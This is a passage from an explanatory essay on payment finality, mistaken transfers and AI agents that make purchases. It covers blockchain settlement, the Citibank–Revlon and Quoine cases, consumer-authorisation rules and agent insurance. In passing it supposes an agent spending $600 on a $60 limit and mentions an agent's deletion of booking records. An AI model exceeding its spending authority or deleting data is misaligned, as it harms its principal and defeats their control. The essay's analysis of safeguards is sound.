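| Who can act afterwards | The shop can refund her; her bank can use a chargeback | The service can refund her; Circle can freeze the money; the network could, rarely, drop or override the transfer |

### How final is a blockchain transfer?

On Bitcoin, computers compete to add blocks of transfers to the ledger, and they treat the version that took the most computing work as the true one. An attacker could secretly build a rival version that leaves out a payment, then publish it if it gets ahead. In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, Satoshi Nakamoto worked out the odds. If the attacker has a share *q* of the computing power, less than half, and is *z* blocks behind, then:

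chance of ever catching up = (q/(1 − q))^z

An attacker with a tenth of the computing power has an 11% chance of catching up from one block behind and about a 0.0002% chance from six. Allowing for progress the attacker may have made while the recipient waited for those six blocks raises the second figure to about 0.024%. An attacker with more than half the power eventually catches up. The EU's proposed regulation calls systems like this "probabilistic".

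Other blockchains have deterministic finality, meaning that a rule determines when a block is final. Since 2022, Ethereum has used computers called validators, which each lock up a deposit and vote on blocks. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the deposits have backed it in two rounds of voting, which normally takes about 13 minutes. A conflicting block could become final only if validators with at least a third of the deposits broke the voting rules, and they would lose money for doing so.

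Many x402 payments run on Base, a network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. Base includes a transfer in a block within a couple of seconds, but the transfer takes perhaps 20 minutes to become final on Ethereum. A supplier shipping a $40,000 gearbox has reason to wait that long, but a service selling a 50-cent list doesn't.

A reorganisation happens when a network switches to a different version of its recent blocks. In August 2020, an attacker replaced more than 3,000 blocks on a smaller network, Ethereum Classic, and spent about $5.6 million twice.

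In June 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, and moved 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million, into a separate fund. The program's rules stopped anyone withdrawing it for about a month, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write software that would move the ether to a program from which the DAO's investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the new software on 20 July, deliberately reversing the transfer. The rest kept the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic.

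The fork left the old blocks in place, so it was closer to a compensating action than an unwind, although it was made without the thief's consent. A minority kept running the old software, and on their ledger, Ethereum Classic, the theft was not reversed. Even deterministic finality lasts only as long as the people running the network keep the same rules.

A stablecoin's issuer can intervene more directly by freezing tokens. Circle can block an address from sending or receiving USDC, and it froze about $75,000 in August 2022 after the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from. A freeze stops the recipient from spending the money but does not reverse the earlier payment. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to somebody else. Neither power gives Anna a right to a refund of her 50 cents if the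 list turns out to be useless.

Under 2022 guidance from CPMI and IOSCO, operators of systemically important stablecoin arrangements should define when a transfer on the ledger becomes irrevocable, disclose any gap between that moment and legal finality, and explain how they would deal with losses if a transfer were reversed during that gap. In a 2023 discussion paper, the Bank of England doubted that systemic stablecoins on permissionless ledgers, which anyone can help run, could yet meet its standards, because settlement might be only probabilistic and there might be nobody accountable for the ledger. Its November 2025 consultation on detailed rules did not exclude such ledgers. A small data service that accepts USDC is too small for most of these rules to apply to it directly.

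### Keeping the model away from settlement

Davidovic and Tourpe see the main danger in letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls. A language model can give different answers to the same question, whereas a payment system must treat the same instruction the same way every time. They divide an agent's payment into three layers:

| Layer | What happens | Anna's charger |
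|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent and orchestration | An AI model interprets the request and plans the purchase | The agent compares chargers and picks one |
| 2. Control and authorisation | Fixed rules accept or reject the plan | Software checks the mandate, the price and the fraud and sanctions rules |
| 3. Settlement | The payment system carries out the instruction unchanged | The banks settle the $60 |

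A plan that fails in the second layer is rejected or sent back to the agent for revision. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend this model for building such systems and say it does not describe every existing system. They also accept that a fixed rule in the second layer can be a bad one, because people choose the rules.

Suppose the charger doesn't fit because the agent misread the compatibility list. Anna glanced at the screen and signed, and the shop sent exactly what she had signed for. Every check in the second layer gave the correct result and the third layer settled a valid payment, so nothing in the model would have caught the mistake.

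Such mistakes are unlikely to be rare. On ShellBench, a test of everyday agent tasks built from more than 10 million anonymised interactions, the most advanced models failed more than a third of the time, 凤凰网科技 reports. Most of those tasks were presumably not purchases, and a person who approves each payment will catch some of the errors.

The separation limits the damage. An agent that misreads a list can waste $60, but a fixed price limit stops it from spending $6,000. The separation also shows that a pending state belongs at the end of the second layer.

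The description of the third layer overstates the finality of some blockchains. Davidovic and Tourpe class distributed ledgers with RTGS systems as infrastructure that settles with legal finality. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that settlement on a blockchain is neither instantaneous nor deterministic, because transfers can arrive late, in a different order or with only probabilistic confirmation. An agent that sees no confirmation may therefore make the same payment again.

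### Paid but not delivered

The data service could take Anna's 50 cents and return an empty file, and the purchase would still count as successful under x402's test. Zhang and colleagues call this weak connection between payment and service the more fundamental problem in settlement between agents. The ledger proves that the money arrived, but any record of what the service delivered is in a separate log.

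In some systems, even the time of payment is unclear. To save fees, two agents may exchange signed promises to pay and record only the final total on the blockchain. The seller may treat each promise as payment, while the buyer's software waits for the transfer to appear in a block. Zhang and colleagues found no single point of finality that both sides would have to accept.

One proposal, A402, makes payment and service depend on each other. The service can complete the payment only by releasing a secret that depends on having done the work. This resembles the exchange of bonds for cash on T2S, and it would deal with the empty file. It would not help if the service ran the right query on an out-of-date list. A charger is harder still, because no cryptographic secret can show that it fits a laptop. RAILS addresses that kind of question by weighing evidence while the money is in escrow, which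 takes time.

The survey compares designs and doesn't measure how often services fail to deliver, so it doesn't show how large the problem is. If a seller fails to deliver a 50-cent list, the agent could stop using that seller. But small payments can add up to more than the principal meant to spend, much as split payments for the gearbox could exceed the agent's limit.

### Binding an approval to one payment

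An attacker or a faulty agent might change the payment between Anna's approval and settlement. *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) proposes a check at the last possible moment. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards. The draft has one author, is not a standard, and expires on 28 February 2027.

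Under the proposal, an agent's instruction has no effect by itself. A separate checker compares it with the mandate and issues a permission for one payment, tied to the amount, currency, payee, payment rail and purpose. In Das's example, the permission covers €150 to one supplier by instant transfer and lasts ten seconds. The system that moves the money first compares the live instruction with the permission. If they match, it uses up the permission and makes the payment in a single step.

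This would stop someone from changing an approved payment of 50 to 5,000, or sending the same payment twice. It could also stop a queued payment after the principal revokes the agent's authority, which the 14:05 example showed is difficult. Das's use of "finality" is unusual because the draft covers whether a payment may settle and leaves its legal status afterwards to the rail.

Das reports no trial results and suggests that a bank start with one payment route. Under the proposed rollout, payment firms would let existing customers continue without the new permission, so an attacker with an ordinary access token might be able to omit it. A firm could prevent this by requiring the permission for every payment from an agent's account. An order for the wrong charger would pass either way, because the price, shop and purpose all match.

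### An agent that manages a bank's cash

Agents could also help banks decide when to send payments into an RTGS system. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o3 model gives sensible advice on this. They described three situations to the model and ran each prompt ten times in fresh sessions.

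In the first scenario, a bank had $10 and two $1 payments to make, but might need to make an urgent $10 payment in the next period. The model held back both small payments every time. It did the same in all ten runs when the researchers set the chance of the urgent payment at 0.5%, and in seven of ten at 0.1%.

In the second, the bank had $10 and payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It had a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. The model was consistent, sending only the $1 in nine of ten runs and nothing in the other, but Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that this was not fully optimal. Sending only the $2 would have cleared twice as much and left the bank with the same 90% chance of having $10 for the urgent payment.

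In the third, the bank had to decide how much money to set aside in advance, at a cost of 1.5%. It owed $5 in the first period and had a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. It also had a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period. The model set aside $5 in eight runs and more in the others.

Setting aside $5 is reasonable, but the published summary of the model's reasoning covers the case where both incoming payments fail, and a single failure would leave the bank short. If the two payments are independent, the chance of a shortfall when the urgent payment falls due is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%.

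The researchers also had a ChatGPT agent complete an online questionnaire by itself. When a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million asked for several transfers of $50 million, the agent tended to ask for human help.

The agent never controlled real money, the scenarios were far simpler than a bank's working day, and o3 is now an old model. Aldasoro and Desai call the work a first step and leave open what happens when several banks use such agents. Holding a payment back looks safe for one bank, because it can still send the payment later but can't recall a settled one. But if every bank's agent held payments back over a 0.5% risk, the queues in RTGS systems would get longer.

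## Who bears the loss when a final action was a mistake?

If Anna's agent buys the wrong charger, her $60 payment becomes final like any other. Finality means only that the transfer stands, so she may still have a claim against the shop, her bank or the company that runs the agent. Recital 13 of the EU's finality directive leaves the question of who should end up with the money to other law.

Such a claim is usually for restitution or damages. In restitution, a recipient must give back a gain it has no right to keep, even if it did nothing wrong. In damages, a party that broke a contract or acted carelessly must pay for the harm, whether or not it gained from it. Either way, the money returns as a new payment, but the party that lost it has to find the right defendant and prove the claim, and the defendant has to be able to pay.

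### Citibank's $894 million

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. By mistake, it also sent them $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan three years early. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, describes the payment in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022).

Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one. The easiest way to record this in Citibank's software was to enter a full repayment and direct the loan amount to an internal account. To keep the money inside the bank, staff had to set three fields to that account, but they set only one. Three people approved the transaction, and all believed that setting one field was enough. One of them saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and he was already expecting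 interest to be paid out.

Citibank found the error the next morning and began asking for the money back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million. Ten other managers refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was in such trouble that its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so they had good reason to want to keep the money.

Under New York law, the recipient of a mistaken payment must normally return it, unless the recipient has relied on it so heavily that returning it would be unjust. Under an exception called discharge for value, a creditor who receives money in payment of a debt can keep it if the creditor neither caused the mistake nor had notice of it. New York's highest court adopted this exception in 1991 in *Banque Worms*, partly to promote finality in wire transfers. In that case, a bank had mistakenly repaid a client's loan, which was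 already due, after the client changed its mind about paying.

The trial court applied the exception in 2021 and let Revlon's lenders keep the money. The lenders had each received exactly what Revlon owed them. They had not misled Citibank, and the court found that they had no notice of the mistake.

The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in 2022 for two reasons. The first was that the lenders had enough warning to make inquiries. Herrick's *Revlon Lenders Must Return $500 Million Mistaken Wire Transfer to Citibank, N.A* lists two of the red flags: nobody had announced an early repayment, and Revlon was in financial distress. The statements that Citibank sent with the money also mentioned only interest. A reasonably prudent investor would have telephoned Citibank, according to Reed Smith's *Second Circuit orders refund of Citibank's $500 million payment*. None of the ten managers called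 Citibank or Revlon, although an employee of one had asked colleagues, "Could this be a mistake?" (She later testified that she was wondering whether the report of the payment was wrong.)

The other reason was that the loan was not yet due. JD Supra's *What Inquiring Minds Should Have Known* explains that the exception requires a "present entitlement" to the money, which a lender has only once the debt is due. Keeping the money would have given the lenders a windfall, while returning it left them with the loan they had agreed to make.

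Revlon filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, before the appeal was decided. If the lenders had won, any claim Citibank had against Revlon would have been against a bankrupt company. The decision put the risk of Revlon's failure back on the lenders, who had accepted it when they made the loan.

Citibank was also lucky that the money was still there. It sued within a week, and the trial court promptly barred the managers from moving the disputed funds. An agent that manages a firm's cash could invest an unexpected payment within seconds, before the sender noticed the mistake. The firm might then argue that it had relied on the money. If courts accepted that argument, firms would do better with software that did not respond to warning signs than with staff who might ask the sender about the payment. It would be fairer to expect the software to flag any payment that would surprise a prudent person.

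### Trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine, which operated a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, reversed a mistake itself and ended up liable for doing so. The dispute, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), began on 13 April 2017, when Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its programs. That program placed most of the orders that kept the market supplied, and it stopped placing new ones for trades between the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether.

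Over the next six days the existing orders dwindled. Quoine's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and bought ether for them at the best price available. By then the best offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the two customers bought 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price, for 3,092 bitcoin, which was more than they had in their accounts.

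Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. But its terms stated that once it had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible", and the court held that this bound Quoine as well as its customers. Quoine argued that the contract included an unwritten right to reverse trades at abnormal prices. The court rejected this because it adds terms only where a contract has left a gap, and this one already covered reversals.

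Quoine had also said on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not told customers that its terms had changed. The court also read it as covering only prices that the system had got wrong, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly what its programmer intended. A stock exchange with a published price threshold could have cancelled such trades without breaking its own rules.

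Quoine's main defence was that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. These rules were hard to apply because nobody on either side knew about the trades when the programs made them.

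The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's program was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input, so its behaviour reflected choices that a person had already made. The judges asked whether Maxime Boonen, who designed it, knew that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and meant to take advantage of that mistake. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place.

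They found no such plan. Boonen had included the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had already lowered it from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and he didn't know about Quoine's fault. The majority also thought the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, rather than about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what any trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine set the trades aside, while protecting any innocent buyer to whom B2C2 had resold the bitcoin. His approach seems fairer to the two customers, but it leaves a seller unsure whether a trade will stand until people have looked at it. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin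 on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much since the trades, and left damages to a later hearing. In practice, Quoine's reversal of the trades therefore stood, but Quoine had to pay damages for it.

The majority's method is harder to apply to an AI agent. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". If an agent built on a language model offers ether at 10 bitcoin, the model's developers may never have considered such a trade, and the agent's principal may have typed only "make me some money". But the majority did count what the person running the program knew up to the time of the contract, so a principal who discovers that an agent is profiting from other people's errors and leaves it running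 could be in a weaker position than Boonen was.

### Mistakes made with machines

American law has a specific rule for people who make a mistake while dealing with a computer. It is section 10(2) of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has enacted. The version in the West Virginia Code's *Effect of change or error* applies when an individual makes an error in dealing with another person's "electronic agent", such as a shop's automated checkout. The individual can avoid the transaction if the checkout gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. On learning of it, the individual must also meet three conditions:

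- promptly tell the other side about the error and that they did not intend to be bound;
- take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or destroy it if the other side asks;
- not have used the goods or received any benefit from them.

Suppose Anna types 10 instead of 1 when buying a charger, and the shop takes the order without showing her a summary. She can cancel if she tells the shop promptly and sends the unused chargers back. If the shop showed her the quantity and let her change it, section 10(2) doesn't help her. Shops therefore have a reason to add a confirmation screen. Their terms of sale can't override the rule, because *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110* (2002), like the model statute, bars the parties from changing it by agreement.

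The rule probably doesn't protect Anna if her own agent orders the ten chargers. It covers an error "made by the individual", and here one program made an error in dealing with another. The official comment printed with Colorado's version describes the rule as covering transactions between an individual and a machine. Anna could argue that she caused the error by giving an unclear instruction, but she gave it to her own agent, not the shop's.

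She might instead argue that the program is the electronic agent of the company that runs it. That could help her avoid a purchase from that company, but her purchase from the shop would still be binding. The factory in the earlier examples could not use section 10(2) because it is not an individual.

When section 10 doesn't apply, the parties have to rely on their contract and the ordinary law of mistake. Anna would then face much the same problem as Quoine, because she would probably have to show that the shop knew, or should have known, that the order was wrong. The shop might notice something odd about an order for ten chargers to one address, but it would have no reason to question an order for one charger of the wrong model.

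A newer text deals with agents more directly. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) comes from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law and has no force until a country enacts it. It covers contracts that involve AI and contracts made between machines, according to the UN Information Service (2024). Under Article 7, a party cannot disown an automated system's action merely because the outcome was unexpected. Article 8, which UNCITRAL printed in square brackets, contains an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an action if both of these are true:

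- the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party did not expect it.

The factory may escape a mistaken order if the supplier should have suspected the mistake, as it probably should when the factory's agent orders 4,000 gearboxes instead of four. But if the agent orders one gearbox with the wrong shaft size, the factory is bound because the supplier has no reason to suspect anything.

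Article 8 is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, because its test is what each side could have expected, with no need to establish first what a programmer intended. It could still be hard to apply, because a principal who knows that agents sometimes misread specifications may struggle to show that it could not reasonably have expected a misreading.

### Did the customer authorise the payment?

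A bank must usually refund its customer most or all of an unauthorised payment, whether or not anyone can recover the money from the recipient. This rule is hard to apply when an agent exceeds its instructions, because the customer did authorise the agent to do something.

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers who pay electronically from a bank account, including by debit card. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else started without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or password, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if, for example, a relative or co-worker with the card makes payments that the consumer didn't allow.

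Suppose Anna gives her agent her debit card details and a limit of $60, and it spends $600. She bears the loss if the law treats the agent, or the company that runs it, like the relative in the commentary. She also bears it if the law treats the agent as a tool, because she then made the payment herself. She can limit further losses by telling both her bank and the company that the agent may no longer make payments. Later transfers should then count as unauthorised even if the agent still has her card details.

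Her position may be better if the agent never had her card details. If the bank issued a substitute card number limited to $60 and then let through a $600 charge, she could argue that she never gave the agent access to the other $540.

Under EU and UK law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment. A record that somebody used the right credentials is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

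A European customer could therefore argue that consent to spend €60 was not consent to spend €600. A signed mandate would be useful evidence if the bank had agreed to treat the mandate's spending limit as part of the consent. If the bank never saw the limit, it might reply that the customer had agreed to accept any payment made with the customer's credentials. It might also argue that giving those credentials to an agent was gross negligence, in which case the customer could bear the whole loss.

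| What went wrong | US bank account or debit card | EU or UK payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought the wrong item within its limit | Authorised | Authorised |
| The agent had the customer's credentials and exceeded its limit | Probably authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop | Arguably unauthorised if the limit was part of the consent |
| An attacker took control of the agent | Arguably unauthorised | Probably unauthorised, but the customer may pay if grossly negligent |

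These are readings of rules written before such agents existed, and courts may interpret the rules differently. The reading in the first row is the least doubtful, and the situation it covers is probably the most common. A customer who gets the wrong charger will usually have to rely on the shop's returns policy or a chargeback, and a chargeback may fail if the shop sent what the agent ordered.

### Insuring an agent's mistakes

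Someone could also agree in advance to cover the loss. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a set of rules for holding an agent's fee and insuring the money it handles. They argue that users now typically pay the fee in advance and bear the remaining risk. Some of them work for t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code, or for Virtuals, which has its own protocol for trade between agents.

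For a task such as writing a report, the user mostly risks the fee, so ARS holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator has checked the work. Escrow is not enough if the agent must spend the user's money before anyone can check the result, so ARS then adds an underwriter, which charges a premium and promises to pay for specified failures.

In the paper's example, Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. He puts the provider's $2 fee in escrow and pays the underwriter a 20-cent premium. The provider deposits $1 as collateral. The provider's agent receives the $10 only after these three steps. It later submits the bank's receipt, which the evaluator compares with the signed agreement.

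The bank transfer stays final in every case. If the exchange succeeded, the provider receives its fee and gets its deposit back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss up to the policy's limit, and the provider may lose its deposit. If Andy declines the insurance or the provider refuses to pay the deposit, the task can go ahead only if Andy expressly accepts the whole risk.

Hua and colleagues tested the insurance part with a simulated market of 5,000 tasks. The underwriter estimates *p*, the probability that a task will fail, and sets the deposit and the premium for an amount *M*:

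deposit = σM, where σ = 1/(1 + e^(−s(p − m)))

premium = p(1 − σ)M(1 + λ)

Here *m* is the level of risk at which the provider must deposit half the amount, *s* controls how sharply the deposit rises around that level, and *λ* is the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. For a $1,000 task with a 15% chance of failure, the provider deposits $378 if *m* is 0.20 and *s* is 10. If the task fails, the underwriter pays the other $622, so the premium before margin is 15% of that, or about $93.

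The user's expected loss without insurance is $150, so a $93 premium is a good price. The premium is low because the provider's deposit covers part of each loss. In the simulation, however, providers agree to a deposit of this size only about 60% of the time.

With perfect risk estimates, the results varied with the underwriter's margin:

| Margin (λ) | Share of tasks for which users chose insurance | Reduction in users' losses |
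|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.6% | 61% |
| 100% | 12.6% | 24% |

The reduction in losses doesn't count the premiums users paid, so it overstates how much better off they were. The underwriter had a deficit of 1,412 when it charged no margin, and its largest surplus was 9,431, with a margin of 60%. Hua and colleagues conclude that a margin is necessary. It probably is in practice, since an underwriter has costs. But the formula should break even on average without a margin, so a deficit of that size in a single simulation could be bad luck.

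Wrong risk estimates mattered more. When the underwriter missed every sign of risk, insurance looked cheap and users chose it for 82% of tasks. Their losses fell by as much as 91% in such conditions, but the underwriter's deficit reached 67,483. A real underwriter would have gone bankrupt long before then, leaving claims unpaid.

Hua and colleagues did not calibrate the simulation to real failure rates, and they see risk estimation as the main obstacle. Past data may be of little use in estimating how often a new model will fail. The simulation also treats each failure as independent, but many agents run on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

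### Compensation or more time to undo?

A mistaken payment moves money without destroying anything. If the recipient can and must return it, restitution can put both sides roughly where they started, apart from the time and legal fees spent. But once a supplier has made the wrong gearbox, the steel and labour have already been used. Insurance can move that loss from the factory to an insurer, but only a check before production starts can prevent it.

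A longer right to reverse would help the factory, but the supplier would have to wait to be sure the order was final, as merchants already do with chargebacks. Compensation lets the supplier rely on the order while someone else pays for the factory's mistake, so it suits actions that other people quickly rely on, such as B2C2's trades.

But compensation through the courts is slow. The appeal decision in Citibank's case came more than two years after the payment. The appeal ruling that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 came almost three years after the trades, and no court had yet set the damages. A lawsuit is impractical for a $60 charger, so small losses need a refund that doesn't require one, like the reimbursement that British banks now give many scam victims.

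Full compensation can also make people careless. A factory that knows its insurer will pay for a wrong gearbox has less reason to compare the order with the specification. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer. ARS uses the deposit to put part of the loss on the provider. This makes sense if the provider's agent made the error, but not if the user gave the agent the wrong shaft size.

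Hua and colleagues list privacy harm, defamation and psychological harm among the failures that have no agreed measure in money. A court can still award damages, and the prospect of paying them may make companies more careful, but the victim does not get back what they lost.

The PocketOS deletion falls between these cases. Compensation could have covered the business lost during the outage but could not have recreated the booking records. When data is hard to replace and nobody else relies on its deletion, a longer period for undoing the deletion is better than a promise to pay.

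If an agent emails a patient's medical records to a stranger, neither damages nor a right to recall the email would restore the patient's privacy, so a delay helps only if it comes before the email is sent.

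## Whose rules apply when an action crosses borders?

A finality rule protects a payment only under the law that applies to it. A currency trade involves two payments, usually in two countries, and one can become final while the other never happens.

### Paid in Germany, unpaid in New York

On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had speculated on the dollar and lost far more than its own capital. Other banks had agreed to give it Deutsche marks in exchange for dollars. Herstatt had already received the marks in Germany, according to CLS's *BIS Triennial Survey 2025*, but it had not yet sent the dollars, because it was still morning in New York. (CLS is a company that banks later set up to prevent such losses.)

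Suppose one of those banks had paid Herstatt 25 million marks in exchange for $10 million. It could not take the marks back, and its claim for the dollars was against a failed bank. Finality normally protects the recipient of a payment, which here was Herstatt. The other bank lost money because it paid the marks hours before the dollars were due, although neither country's payment system had malfunctioned.

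### Making each payment wait for the other

Payment versus payment closes that gap by making the two payments conditional on each other. CLS has offered this service since 2002. Suppose Bank A sells Bank B €9 million for $10 million, and both send instructions to CLS. According to CLS's *Keeping settlement risk high on the public policy agenda*, each instruction settles only if the other does. If Bank B fails before paying in its dollars, Bank A keeps its euros. Bank A may still lose something, because it has to find another buyer and the exchange rate may have moved, but not the whole €9 million.

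Most currency trading still settles in other ways. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), estimates that payment versus payment covered 36% of the amount settled on an average day in April 2025. The accompanying data from BIS give this breakdown:

| How the trades settled | Amount per day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Payment versus payment | $5.2 trillion | 36% |
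| Within one banking group, or with an internal safeguard | $5.4 trillion | 38% |
| After netting | $2.2 trillion | 15% |
| With the full amount at risk | $1.4 trillion | 10% |

Netting reduced the $2.2 trillion in the third row to $337 billion in payments, but a party could still make one of those payments and receive nothing in return, as happened when Herstatt failed.

CLS handles 18 currencies, but not the Chinese renminbi or the Turkish lira. Traders used payment versus payment for 40% of the amount in pairs of currencies that CLS covers, and for only 12% in other pairs. But the trade publication FX Markets reports that nearly a quarter of the fully exposed amount could have settled this way, which would be roughly $350 billion a day.

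### Which country's law governs a failed bank?

Even when two payments are linked, a liquidator may later be able to cancel one of them under another country's law. Countries therefore need conflict-of-laws rules, which determine which country's law applies to a particular question.

Suppose a French bank belongs to a payment system governed by German law. It has given bonds to the system's operator as collateral, and a register in Luxembourg records the operator's rights to them. A French court then declares the bank bankrupt. The finality law described earlier, the European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), divides the legal questions among the three countries' laws. Under Article 8, German law determines the bank's rights and obligations as a member of the system. Under Article 9, Luxembourg law determines the operator's rights to the collateral,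 because the register is there. French law can still govern most of the rest of the bankruptcy.

The members of a system choose its governing law, but it must be the law of an EU country where at least one of them has its head office. Unlike a choice made in an ordinary contract, theirs also affects people who never agreed to it, such as the French bank's other creditors, because the Directive is legislation that every member state has to apply.

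When a payment passes between two linked systems, each may set a different time at which the order counts as entered. Suppose an order enters the first system at 14:00 and the second at 14:10, and a court opens insolvency proceedings against the sender at 14:05. The order has full protection in the first system but only the weaker protection for late orders in the second. If it loses that weaker protection, a default in the second system could harm members of the first.

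The Directive requires linked systems to coordinate their moments of entry and irrevocability "to the extent possible", but it does not require a single shared moment. One system's rules on these moments do not change another's unless the rules of all the linked systems expressly provide otherwise.

### Systems outside the EU

Article 8 applies only to systems governed by the law of an EU country. Member states may choose to extend the Directive's protection to their own banks when those banks join foreign systems. Whether a foreign system is protected when a member fails can therefore depend on which EU country the member is from. ISDA warned in April 2026 that foreign systems may refuse members from countries that offer no protection.

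The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would also define the three moments of finality, would replace these national arrangements with a registration procedure. A foreign operator would apply through ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The authority in each country where the system has a member could then register it for that country. The Commission considered a single EU-wide registration run by ESMA and the central banks, but concluded that these bodies would need many more staff and that this might cause delays.

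The proposal also covers collateral recorded on a ledger with no identifiable location. In that case, the law governing the system would determine who has rights to the collateral.

ISDA supports a common procedure, and its members would benefit from easier access to foreign systems. Several of its objections concern the details:

- A system may need a member in a country before it can register there, but it may be unwilling or legally unable to admit one until it has registered.
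- The protection may extend only to transfer orders, leaving netting and collateral uncertain, and only to certain kinds of member, such as banks and investment firms.
- A foreign system's rules would have to identify the moment of entry as well as the moments of irrevocability and final settlement. Principle 8, the international standard, requires only the last two.

The first problem looks easy to fix by letting a system register before it admits a member. The third is harder. ISDA would drop the requirement because a system can meet the international standard without it. But the EU's protection depends on whether an order entered the system before or after the court's decision, so a court would need a way to establish when the order entered. The EU could accept any clear definition of the time of entry in the foreign system's rules without prescribing one.

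### One trigger for seven legal systems

BIS's May 2026 report *Project Agorá* describes an attempt to make a single international payment final under several legal systems at once. BIS and the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, built a prototype with central banks from Britain, the United States, the euro area, Japan, South Korea, Mexico and Switzerland, and with more than 40 financial firms. In the prototype, banks hold tokenised money, meaning ordinary bank balances recorded on distributed ledgers. A shared ledger records commercial bank deposits, and each jurisdiction has its own ledger for central bank money.

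A payment from a British company to a Korean one would go through these steps:

1. The Korean company's bank confirms that the company has the account named in the payment.
2. The platform finds a route. Every bank along it runs its own checks for sanctions, for money laundering and fraud, and for other requirements such as Korea's rules on capital flows. Each bank reports a pass or a fail for each of the three categories, and a single fail ends the payment.
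3. If every bank passes the payment, the platform locks the money so that nobody can use it for anything else.
4. The platform issues an "atomic settlement trigger", an instruction that makes all the necessary changes to the ledgers follow.
5. The ledgers update the balances, though not all at the same instant.

Banks today usually run their checks one after another as the payment passes along the chain. Here they run them in parallel, before any money moves.

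The last step would create a legal problem if each ledger's update were the finality point in its own jurisdiction, because a bank might fail between updates. One part of the payment would then be protected and another might not be, which is the Herstatt problem again. The project therefore attaches the legal effect to the trigger, the one event that causes all the updates.

The jurisdictions also differ on when insolvency protection begins, so the platform's rules would give the trigger a different legal meaning in each. Two invented countries show how this works:

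| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency law protects a payment once it is | Irrevocable | Finally settled |
| Under the platform's rules, the trigger makes the payment | Irrevocable | Finally settled |
| The debt between the banks ends | When the local ledger updates | At the trigger |

If the platform issues the trigger at 14:04 and a bank fails at 14:05, the payment is protected in both countries, even if Country X's ledger updates at 14:06. Both countries have to recognise the same event, and the platform has to ensure that every irrevocable payment also settles, but the countries can define finality differently.

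The project's legal analysis found that finality is achievable in all seven jurisdictions, but it depends on technical, operational and contractual requirements that the participants still have to work out to fit each country's law. Some countries may also need to designate parts of the platform as a payment system. The project did not decide how the platform would be run or how each country's law would classify it. BIS presents the analysis as a technical review of legislation, not as a legal opinion.

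The next stage of Project Agorá is to try some transactions with real money, according to BIS's *Project Agorá shows how tokenisation can improve wholesale cross-border payments* (2026). The Bank of Canada has also joined the project.

### An agent acting in three countries

Suppose the factory from the earlier examples is in Germany. Its agent orders the $40,000 gearbox from a supplier in Japan, using a purchasing tool hosted in Virginia. The three companies don't belong to a common system, and neither the Directive nor Project Agorá covers the order, but the companies could still borrow some methods from them.

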